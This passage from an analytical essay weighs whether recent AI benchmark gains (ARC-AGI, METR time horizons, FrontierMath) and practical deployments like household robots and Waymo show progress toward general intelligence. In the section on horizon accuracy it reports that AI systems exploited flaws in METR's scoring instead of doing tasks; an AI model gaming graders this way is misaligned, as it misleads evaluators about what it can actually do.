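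The standard test had not exposed the problem because sentences that share most of their words usually do agree in meaning. BERT had learned this real pattern in its training examples instead of what the researchers wanted it to learn. A forecaster who looked only at the standard score would have overestimated how well BERT understood sentences. Today's large language models have no trouble with this example, so such shortcuts are not a permanent barrier. But a high score is weaker evidence of an ability when nobody has tested the system on cases where a shortcut would give the wrong answer.

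### Watson and AlphaGo

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Mitchell quotes the company's claim that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages." IBM then marketed Watson to hospitals, but in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Success at the quiz was weak evidence that Watson could help treat patients, because a quiz clue has a short answer that somebody has usually written down, while a doctor often has to use incomplete or contradictory records to work out which questions to ask.

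AlphaGo is a harder case for the skeptics because it learned to play, first from games between human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. In 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, neither AlphaGo nor its successor AlphaZero had been applied outside board games. This supported his view that beating people at Go had brought AI no closer to generality.

Seven years later, Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, gave a very different account in *From games to biology and beyond*. He wrote that AlphaZero could teach itself Go, chess or the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and that DeepMind then combined the same approach with language models in AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 a version of Gemini,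 Google's general-purpose model, reached gold-medal standard with an approach inspired by AlphaGo.

Hassabis has an obvious interest in presenting AlphaGo as the start of something larger, and his account doesn't show how much of Gemini's success came from AlphaGo's methods. But it points to an ambiguity in the skeptical argument. A trained program may be useful for only one task, while the method that produced it works for many. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol could not prove a theorem, and researchers had to train AlphaZero separately for each game. Chollet would reasonably credit the researchers with adapting the method, but a forecaster should still care whether it can be adapted, because researchers will keep adapting it. Deep Blue's chess chips had few uses elsewhere, so AlphaGo's victory was better evidence of progress than Deep Blue's, though both programs were equally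 narrow.

Hassabis agrees with the skeptics on some points. He describes DeepMind's scientific models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as "highly specialized." He thinks the biggest scientific breakthroughs will require more general systems. He also thinks AGI would have to be able to invent a game as deep as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found new ways to play it.

### Are language models narrow?

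Mitchell included GPT-3 among the systems that people had wrongly hailed as steps toward general intelligence. The commenter on her paper thought GPT-3 really was such a step, because of what researchers call few-shot learning. If a user gives GPT-3 three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will usually translate the fourth without further training. With different examples, the same model will correct grammar or answer questions.

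When GPT-3 performs a task after being given three examples, it may be using a skill it already had, not showing the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure. It was trained on an enormous amount of text, including many translations, so the examples may only have indicated which skill to use. Chollet had made a similar objection to tests that combine many tasks. If the developers know the tasks in advance, or if the training data covers them, a system can acquire a separate skill for each one, and a high score then shows many skills instead of one general ability. To distinguish general ability from skills acquired in training, researchers need tasks that are new to both the model and its developers.

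GPT-3 was not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, even if it was only choosing among skills it had practiced. Its developers trained a single network to predict text, and it acquired many abilities that nobody had programmed separately. The claim that success at one task is little evidence of success at others is weaker for such a model, because the same training produced success at hundreds of tasks. The skeptics can still argue that all of these tasks resemble the training data. In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning models were capable only of local generalization, rather like the program that looks up similar situations, but he allowed that later methods might do better.

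### What would the argument prove?

Probability theory gives a fairly exact way to state the skeptics' point. Suppose we want to know whether AGI is near, and an AI system has just succeeded at some task. Then:

odds that AGI is near after the success = odds before × (chance of the success if AGI is near ÷ chance of the success if AGI is far off)

The fraction in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. Say a forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a success is four times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, the fraction is 4 and the probability rises to 50 percent. If fast chips and good programmers could have produced the success whether or not AGI is near, the fraction might be only 1.1, and the probability rises to about 22 percent. People who commit the first-step fallacy treat the second kind of success as if it were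 the first.

The skeptics therefore have a strong case about Deep Blue and Watson, and a weaker one about methods that work on many tasks or models that learn new tasks quickly. Their case gives no reason to lower the probability below the 20 percent where the forecaster started. That would require a separate argument, such as the one Dreyfus made in 1965, when he believed that some human abilities would require computers "of an entirely different sort," resembling the brain. The argument about first steps doesn't depend on that belief. Dreyfus declared in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that the attempt to produce general intelligence by programming computers with facts and rules had failed, but even then he added that the failure didn't show it to be impossible.

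By the same reasoning, failure on one task is often weak evidence that AGI is far off. Dreyfus saw chess programs lose to children and thought the programs lacked something essential, but 32 years later a program that still lacked it beat the world champion. A skeptic who distrusts isolated successes should be just as cautious about isolated failures, unless there is reason to think that a weakness affects many tasks and that current methods can't fix it.

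## What do tests of general ability show?

François Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to be new to both the AI and its developers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, has since released two harder versions. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Epoch AI runs a well-known test of difficult mathematics. AI has improved very quickly on all of these since 2025, so the argument is now mostly about what the scores mean.

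### How the ARC tests work

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Suppose a puzzle has these two examples, on a black background:

- The first grid has a red square of four cells, a blue bar of three cells and a green bar of two. Only the red square remains in the answer.
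- The second grid has a red bar of two cells, a yellow square of four and a blue bar of six. Only the blue bar remains.

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the square or the largest shape. In the second example, the red bar and the yellow square both disappear, so of these three rules only keeping the largest shape fits. If the new grid has a green bar of five cells, a red square of four and a purple zigzag of seven, the answer is the zigzag alone.

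Solving an ARC puzzle takes no facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, numbers and shapes. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles should help less than practice does in chess. ARC Prize also keeps many puzzles secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, the organization announces record scores only for puzzles it has not published. Two people who tried the original secret set scored 97 and 98 percent.

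The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, often combine several rules. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize therefore describes the test as fully solvable by people, though an ordinary person might not solve every puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), players must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to discover how to move, what happens when they meet a guard, and where the patrols will go next.

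The score also depends on how many actions the player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A program that wins only after trying everything gets less credit than one that quickly finds a way to win.

### How fast did the scores rise?

AI systems did poorly on the first ARC test for about five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024, when the winning competition entry reached 55.5 percent. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent that December. But o3 scored only 3 percent on the second test, which Chollet and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ARC-AGI-2*.

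| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
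| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November scores, including Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

ARC Prize designs each new test around what current models do badly, so first scores are low partly by design. A forecast, based on the March 2026 scores, that AI was decades from learning unfamiliar games would have needed revising within six months.

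The number of actions is the hardest result for the skeptics to explain. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could win the games. Astra worked out each game while playing it, whereas OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play to master one video game.

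However, ARC Prize counts only the experience a model gets inside the game. Chollet's definition also covers what the model already knew, and Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Designers can choose games in which that knowledge helps very little, but they can't be sure it doesn't help at all. The result therefore shows that a heavily trained model can learn a small new game as efficiently as a person, but not that it could have done so after only as much education as a person gets.

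### What does an adapted setup change?

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that sends it the screen, carries out its moves and controls what information it keeps. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can still use its earlier work.

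OpenAI had looked into the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was struggling to learn as a game went on. The standard harness threw away the model's reasoning and, once the conversation became too long, dropped the oldest part. OpenAI tripled the model's scores by keeping the reasoning and summarizing the conversation instead. It trains its models and runs them in ChatGPT with both of these methods, so the standard harness had removed something they normally rely on.

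ARC Prize's full results for GPT-6 Astra show how much memory matters. At the highest level of reasoning, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapted one. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 percent with the standard harness and 96.7 percent with the adapted one. OpenAI did not get the better result by using more computation, since the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost about $26,000.

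OpenAI announced the "AGI era" based on the 99.9 percent score. The Next Web objected with the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It is fair to criticize OpenAI for advertising its better number, but the headline understates the model's ability. A harness that preserves a model's own thoughts adds no knowledge of the games, whereas Deep Blue's programmers built knowledge of chess into their machine. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly.

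A skeptic can still prefer the standard score. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions, and a flexible mind might make up for a poor memory by learning to take better notes. Only the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on it, even though Astra has the perfect adapted score. But the adapted score seems more relevant for predicting what AI will be able to do at work, because customers will use the model with its memory switched on.

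In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run code. For the game tu93, it wrote a program to solve the maze, added the rules of combat, modeled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize doesn't compare results from this setup with the human results, because its human players couldn't write and run code.

In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra's scores "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had already warned at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Others are more impressed. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, calls Fable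 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven.

### Did the models prepare for the test?

Contamination occurs when test questions, or material very like them, end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory. Keeping the puzzles secret protects against the simplest form of this, but *ARC Prize 2025* describes a subtler one. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits, without mentioning colors or naming the test, but Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the colors that ARC assigns to those digits. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily the answers, so the puzzles were more familiar to it than their designers had intended.

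Developers can also train for a test without seeing the secret questions. The team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, with a score of 24 percent, trained a small model on artificial puzzles of the same general kind. Chollet would credit much of the model's skill to the people who made the puzzles. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a general-purpose model's training was aimed at a particular test.

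One way to test general ability is to give a model work that no developer has trained it for. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare training for a benchmark to teaching a high school student to the SAT, a US college entrance exam. They tested six models on tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newer models still fell short of the employee standard, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

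We would expect this gap if developers had trained for the benchmarks, or if benchmarks contain easier work. Hong and colleagues suspect that both are true. They add that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that distinguish this year's models from last year's, which is a different goal from comparing models with people.

Because of shortcut learning, a score on ARC-style puzzles may also overstate how well a model reasons abstractly. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, built each puzzle around a simple concept and asked models for the rule as well as the answer. Some models gave as many right answers as people did, but their rules relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's did.

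The puzzle about the largest shape shows how this can happen. A model that receives the grid as digits can find the most common digit other than the background and delete everything else. This gives the right answer in both examples and in the test because each shape has its own color. But the method doesn't require the model to identify shapes, and it would fail if two small shapes shared a color.

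Mitchell's team also found that accuracy sometimes understated the models' ability to abstract. When models received the puzzles as pictures, their accuracy dropped sharply, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate this ability. It is probably less misleading in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to get a long series of moves right and a rule that works by accident is likely to fail before the end.

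Many tests have more basic faults. Mantell and Stewart report that in its latest reviews of AI benchmarks, Epoch AI rated one as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge four others because too little information about them had been published.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's task time horizon expresses an AI's ability in human working time. It is unrelated to the horizon length in Cotra's forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve:

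chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t = h.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80 percent horizons were about five times shorter than 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would then complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. If the curve kept its shape, the model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

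The 40 hours in a 40-hour horizon is how long a task takes a person, and AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and has grown faster since. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January, when the record was about five hours, she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

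METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Faisal's summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This agrees with the earlier figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Seven months passed between the two models, and at that rate 12 hours grows to about 46.

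A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so reaching it would take 5.6 more doublings. Those would take 20 months at the recent rate, ending around May 2028, or a little over three years at the older rate. The hardware-parity camp has always extrapolated this way, but from computing power instead of task length. Task length is closer to what forecasters want to know, so extrapolating from it is an improvement, provided METR has measured it correctly and its tasks resemble other work.

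### Are the horizons accurate?

The measured times are less reliable for long tasks than for short ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Most of the times in the November collection are also estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR also judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, because the AI had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

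Choices in the analysis also affect the measured horizons. METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but one that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take most experts. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether this happened.

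Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and allowed a curved relation between task length and difficulty, where METR had assumed a straight line. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models probably achieved some of their earlier doublings with little improvement. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line, so the finding gives little reason to discount the recent doublings.

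The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. At one doubling every four months, that gap is a delay of only about two years, which fits Moravec's picture of a rising flood. Self-driving fits it less well, because its horizon doubled only 0.6 times a year, and at that rate a fortyfold increase takes almost nine years.

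The author and investor Ramez Naam makes the most direct criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied.

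Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could have completed 15 percent of them, an AI would need to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On METR's curve, that alone makes the horizon five times shorter, but it would still leave a gap of about seven or eight times. Naam also compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index rather than with direct measurements of the same models, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

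METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and it compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project. In its experiments, AI did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones. The trend is therefore good evidence that AI is improving rapidly at well-specified technical work, but a week-long horizon does not mean that AI can replace an experienced employee for a week.

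### What do the mathematical results add?

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. The model also solved the one problem that no earlier AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

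Then, in November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years.

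The usual doubts about benchmarks don't apply to this result. Nobody had a proof before, so it could not have been in the training data and developers could not have drilled the model on it. They can still train a model to be good at mathematics. A superficial pattern that happens to give the right answer is no use in a proof, because every step has to follow from earlier ones.

A single proof is less useful than FrontierMath for measuring how often AI succeeds, because researchers choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce. FrontierMath also counts the failures. It shows that AI now routinely solves very hard problems with known answers, and the Riemann hypothesis example shows that AI can also help where the answer is unknown.

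These results are strong evidence against the version of the skeptical argument in which AI only recombines solutions it has already seen. But a lead in mathematics doesn't carry over fully even to programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small compared with the rise of about 12 points in the best overall score in the year to October 2026.

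### Are checkable tasks a special case?

In mathematics and programming, unlike most work, a computer can often check the result. During training, a model can therefore attempt a problem thousands of times while a program rewards the attempts that succeed, and no person has to read any of them. When someone uses the model, it can try many solutions and keep one that passes the check. Neither method works as well for choosing a research topic, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

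A program can also mark nearly every test on which scores have risen so quickly, including ARC puzzles, FrontierMath answers and almost any task in METR's original collection. Researchers choose such tasks because they are easy to grade, and developers can train AI on similar tasks for the same reason. Benchmarks may therefore overrepresent the work that AI learns fastest. A skeptic could accept every result so far and still regard checkable work as one more narrow domain, though an extremely large and valuable one.

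METR's November update includes a small but direct test of this idea. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has tested AI on research of this kind, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

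But the models are improving at these tasks too. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar". Hong and colleagues had to drop the task of making a basic chart from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now leaves part of that work to AI. People judged whether the charts were good enough, so AI can reach a human standard even where there is no automatic check.

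If judgment is only a few years behind mathematics, as using a computer by sight appears to be about two years behind programming, the hardware-parity camp's case is weakened little. If judgment depends on something current training doesn't provide, progress on checkable tasks could continue for a long time without bringing general intelligence much closer. The improvement in METR's ratings slightly favors the first possibility, but it covers one year and very few tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify.

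## Where do capable systems still fall short in practice?

Robots now work in factories, cars drive themselves in a number of cities, and programmers write much of their code with AI, so skeptics can argue from practical use instead of benchmarks. They cite four weaknesses: robots are clumsy, language models don't learn from the work they do, these models guess when they lack a fact, and companies get less finished work out of AI than its abilities would suggest. Some of these are limits of the technology, and others have more to do with how slowly people and organizations change.

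### Household robots

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) rated the best autonomous robots on 14 tasks, on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment." None of the six household tasks got past the middle step, "validated in lab," which means robots had shown most of the necessary skills under controlled conditions.

| Task | Rating | What robots could do |
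|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | Fold 95% of T-shirts and shorts, but 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put clothes away and make beds in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Load a dishwasher or wipe a counter, but not do the whole job |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Pour water, some of it onto the leaves and the floor |
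| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carry a bag, but not take it out of the bin and close it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grill meat or make a sandwich, but not pasta or a salad |

Robots do much better in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that can handle both books and bags of candy, works at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99 percent of the time. A company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots, but a household robot has to cope with a stranger's kitchen and whatever is lying around in it. Rivière and Denain consider coping with unfamiliar settings the main bottleneck, and they warn that a robot filmed doing a chore in one room may not be able to do it in another.

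In September, Figure, a California robotics company, tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered, where they had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Under the strict rules described in 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

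Strict rules like these make a robot look worse than its individual movements are. If a robot puts away each toy with 96 percent reliability, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through 14 toys is:

0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56

To clear the room 99 percent of the time, the system would have to succeed with each toy about 99.93 percent of the time, which means cutting its errors from one toy in 25 to about one in 1,400. This is why a system can do well in a demonstration and still be far from a useful product.

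Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that an otherwise identical model succeeded only 9 percent of the time without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behavior. Figure also found that success rose predictably as it added data. This is encouraging for the hardware-parity camp, since language models improved the same way, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training. But Figure ran the test itself, chose the three chores, and had already trained the robots on them elsewhere. The test therefore showed that the robots could do a familiar chore in a new home, but not that they could learn a new chore there. Rivière and Denain's cooking task requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, and as of February no robot had attempted it.

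Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who in 2017 put human-level AI more than a century away, thinks robot makers are taking the wrong approach to teaching dexterity. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objected that they train their machines mostly on videos of people, which don't record what the hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Engineers had decades of experience recording sound and images before neural networks learned from them, but they have no comparable experience recording touch.

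Figure's results are weak evidence against Brooks's view, because toys, towels and bedding don't need careful handling. Using a key is much harder for robots because it takes precise control of force. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door, and it had probably trained on that lock. Manufacturers are at least adding the missing sense of touch. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes 1X's NEO robot, whose hands can sense pressure and control their grip, but which still lacks reliable autonomy for everyday chores. Buyers pay $20,000 and can book a remote human expert to supervise difficult chores.

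Few humanoid robots do useful work yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports a robotics company founder's estimate that customers installed about 20,000 of them in 2025 but that only a few thousand were actually working. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment. One of the better examples of real work is a ten-month trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where a Figure robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. The robot placed about one part every 50 seconds, working in a fenced-off area on a job that never changed.

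Language models may already be fairly good at deciding what a robot should do. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on an early version of a robotics test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the testers are already adding harder tasks. If models are good at these decisions, the remaining difficulty is mostly in perception and movement, as Moravec's paradox predicts.

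### Driverless cars

Skeptics like to cite driverless cars because so many people predicted when they would arrive. Mitchell collected several of these forecasts. In 2015 the *Guardian* told readers they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have over a million within a year. None of this had happened when Mitchell wrote in 2021.

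The technology did exist in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, where Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a service without human drivers to the public that October. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service covered 14 US cities by September 2026. The fleet sizes for the larger cities in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars, well under a thousandth of *Business Insider*'s 10 million.

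*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the detailed figures that California requires Waymo to publish. The company gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, its cars drove 33.3 million miles there and had 201 collisions, counting even minor contact. That rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles is the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

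Waymo's cars still need human help. Staff remotely helped a stopped car 161,824 times in those three months, about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer. A skeptic can fairly say that this isn't yet the "full self-driving" people expected in 2020, but nobody sits behind the wheel, and having a remote worker answer occasional questions is very different from having a driver in every car.

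A self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations can impress in a demonstration, but it isn't good enough to be a taxi because any long trip will include some of the remaining 1 percent. Progress is slow because engineers then have to deal with rarer and rarer situations, and what they learn from each one helps less with the others, a problem that also arises in other kinds of work. This fits METR's finding that the time horizon for self-driving has grown much more slowly than the one for software.

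The forecasters of 2015 expected driverless cars to become widespread many years too early, and Mitchell was right that the last part of the problem was much harder than it looked. But driving did not turn out to need general intelligence. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a month and can do nothing else, which weakens the case of skeptics who inferred from the difficulty that driving would take a fundamentally different kind of AI.

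### Why don't models learn from their work?

A language model does not get better at a job by doing it. After a few months at a company, it would still be the same model, while a new employee would know which customers are difficult and what the boss means by "soon," usually without having written any of it down.

We can think of a model as a function of two things:

output = f(θ, x)

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights. When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed and only the context, the text available to the model, changes. The model can learn a good deal from the context, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game, but the context has a limited length and is lost when the session ends. Without a record of earlier sessions, the model therefore starts each task without what it learned in them.

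The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model is in use, but this can damage what the model has already learned, because a network stores many skills and facts in the same weights. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. It is serious even for small amounts of new material. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught a language model some new facts by ordinary retraining, then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89 percent. When they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, the score still fell by 71 percent.

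Lin's group had a partial solution. They gave the model a large memory and updated only the entries especially relevant to the new facts. The model uses only a few entries for any particular text. It learned the facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11 percent.

In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT described a model that trains on its own study notes in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model writes notes about a passage and is rewarded when training on them helps it answer questions without seeing the passage. It answered 47 percent correctly, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passage alone. But after learning from many passages in a row, it began to forget the earlier ones. In November 2025, researchers at Google proposed nested learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, much as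 people have short-term and long-term memory. All these groups worked with models far smaller than the leading ones.

AI companies have mostly chosen the simpler method of leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model better notes. In 2025 ChatGPT began drawing on a user's past conversations, and Anthropic gave Claude a way to save files and read them later. OpenAI's adapted setup for the ARC-AGI-3 games also raised GPT-6 Astra's score without changing the weights.

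The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that a model's notes can't replace practice, and used teaching the saxophone as a comparison. In his example, a student tries to play a piece once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play the piece for the first time. No set of notes would be good enough. The comparison works well for physical skills and for judgment that people can't put into words. It is less convincing for office work, because much of that work consists of facts and procedures that somebody could write down with enough patience, and a model can read its notes in seconds.

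Developers can also retrain their models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it can put what it learns from customers' use of one model into another within months. Every copy then benefits, an advantage no human workforce has. But this helps with lessons that are useful to everyone, while an employer mostly wants the model to learn about one company. Updating a separate set of weights for each customer would cost more, and the developer would have to check that each set was still safe and working.

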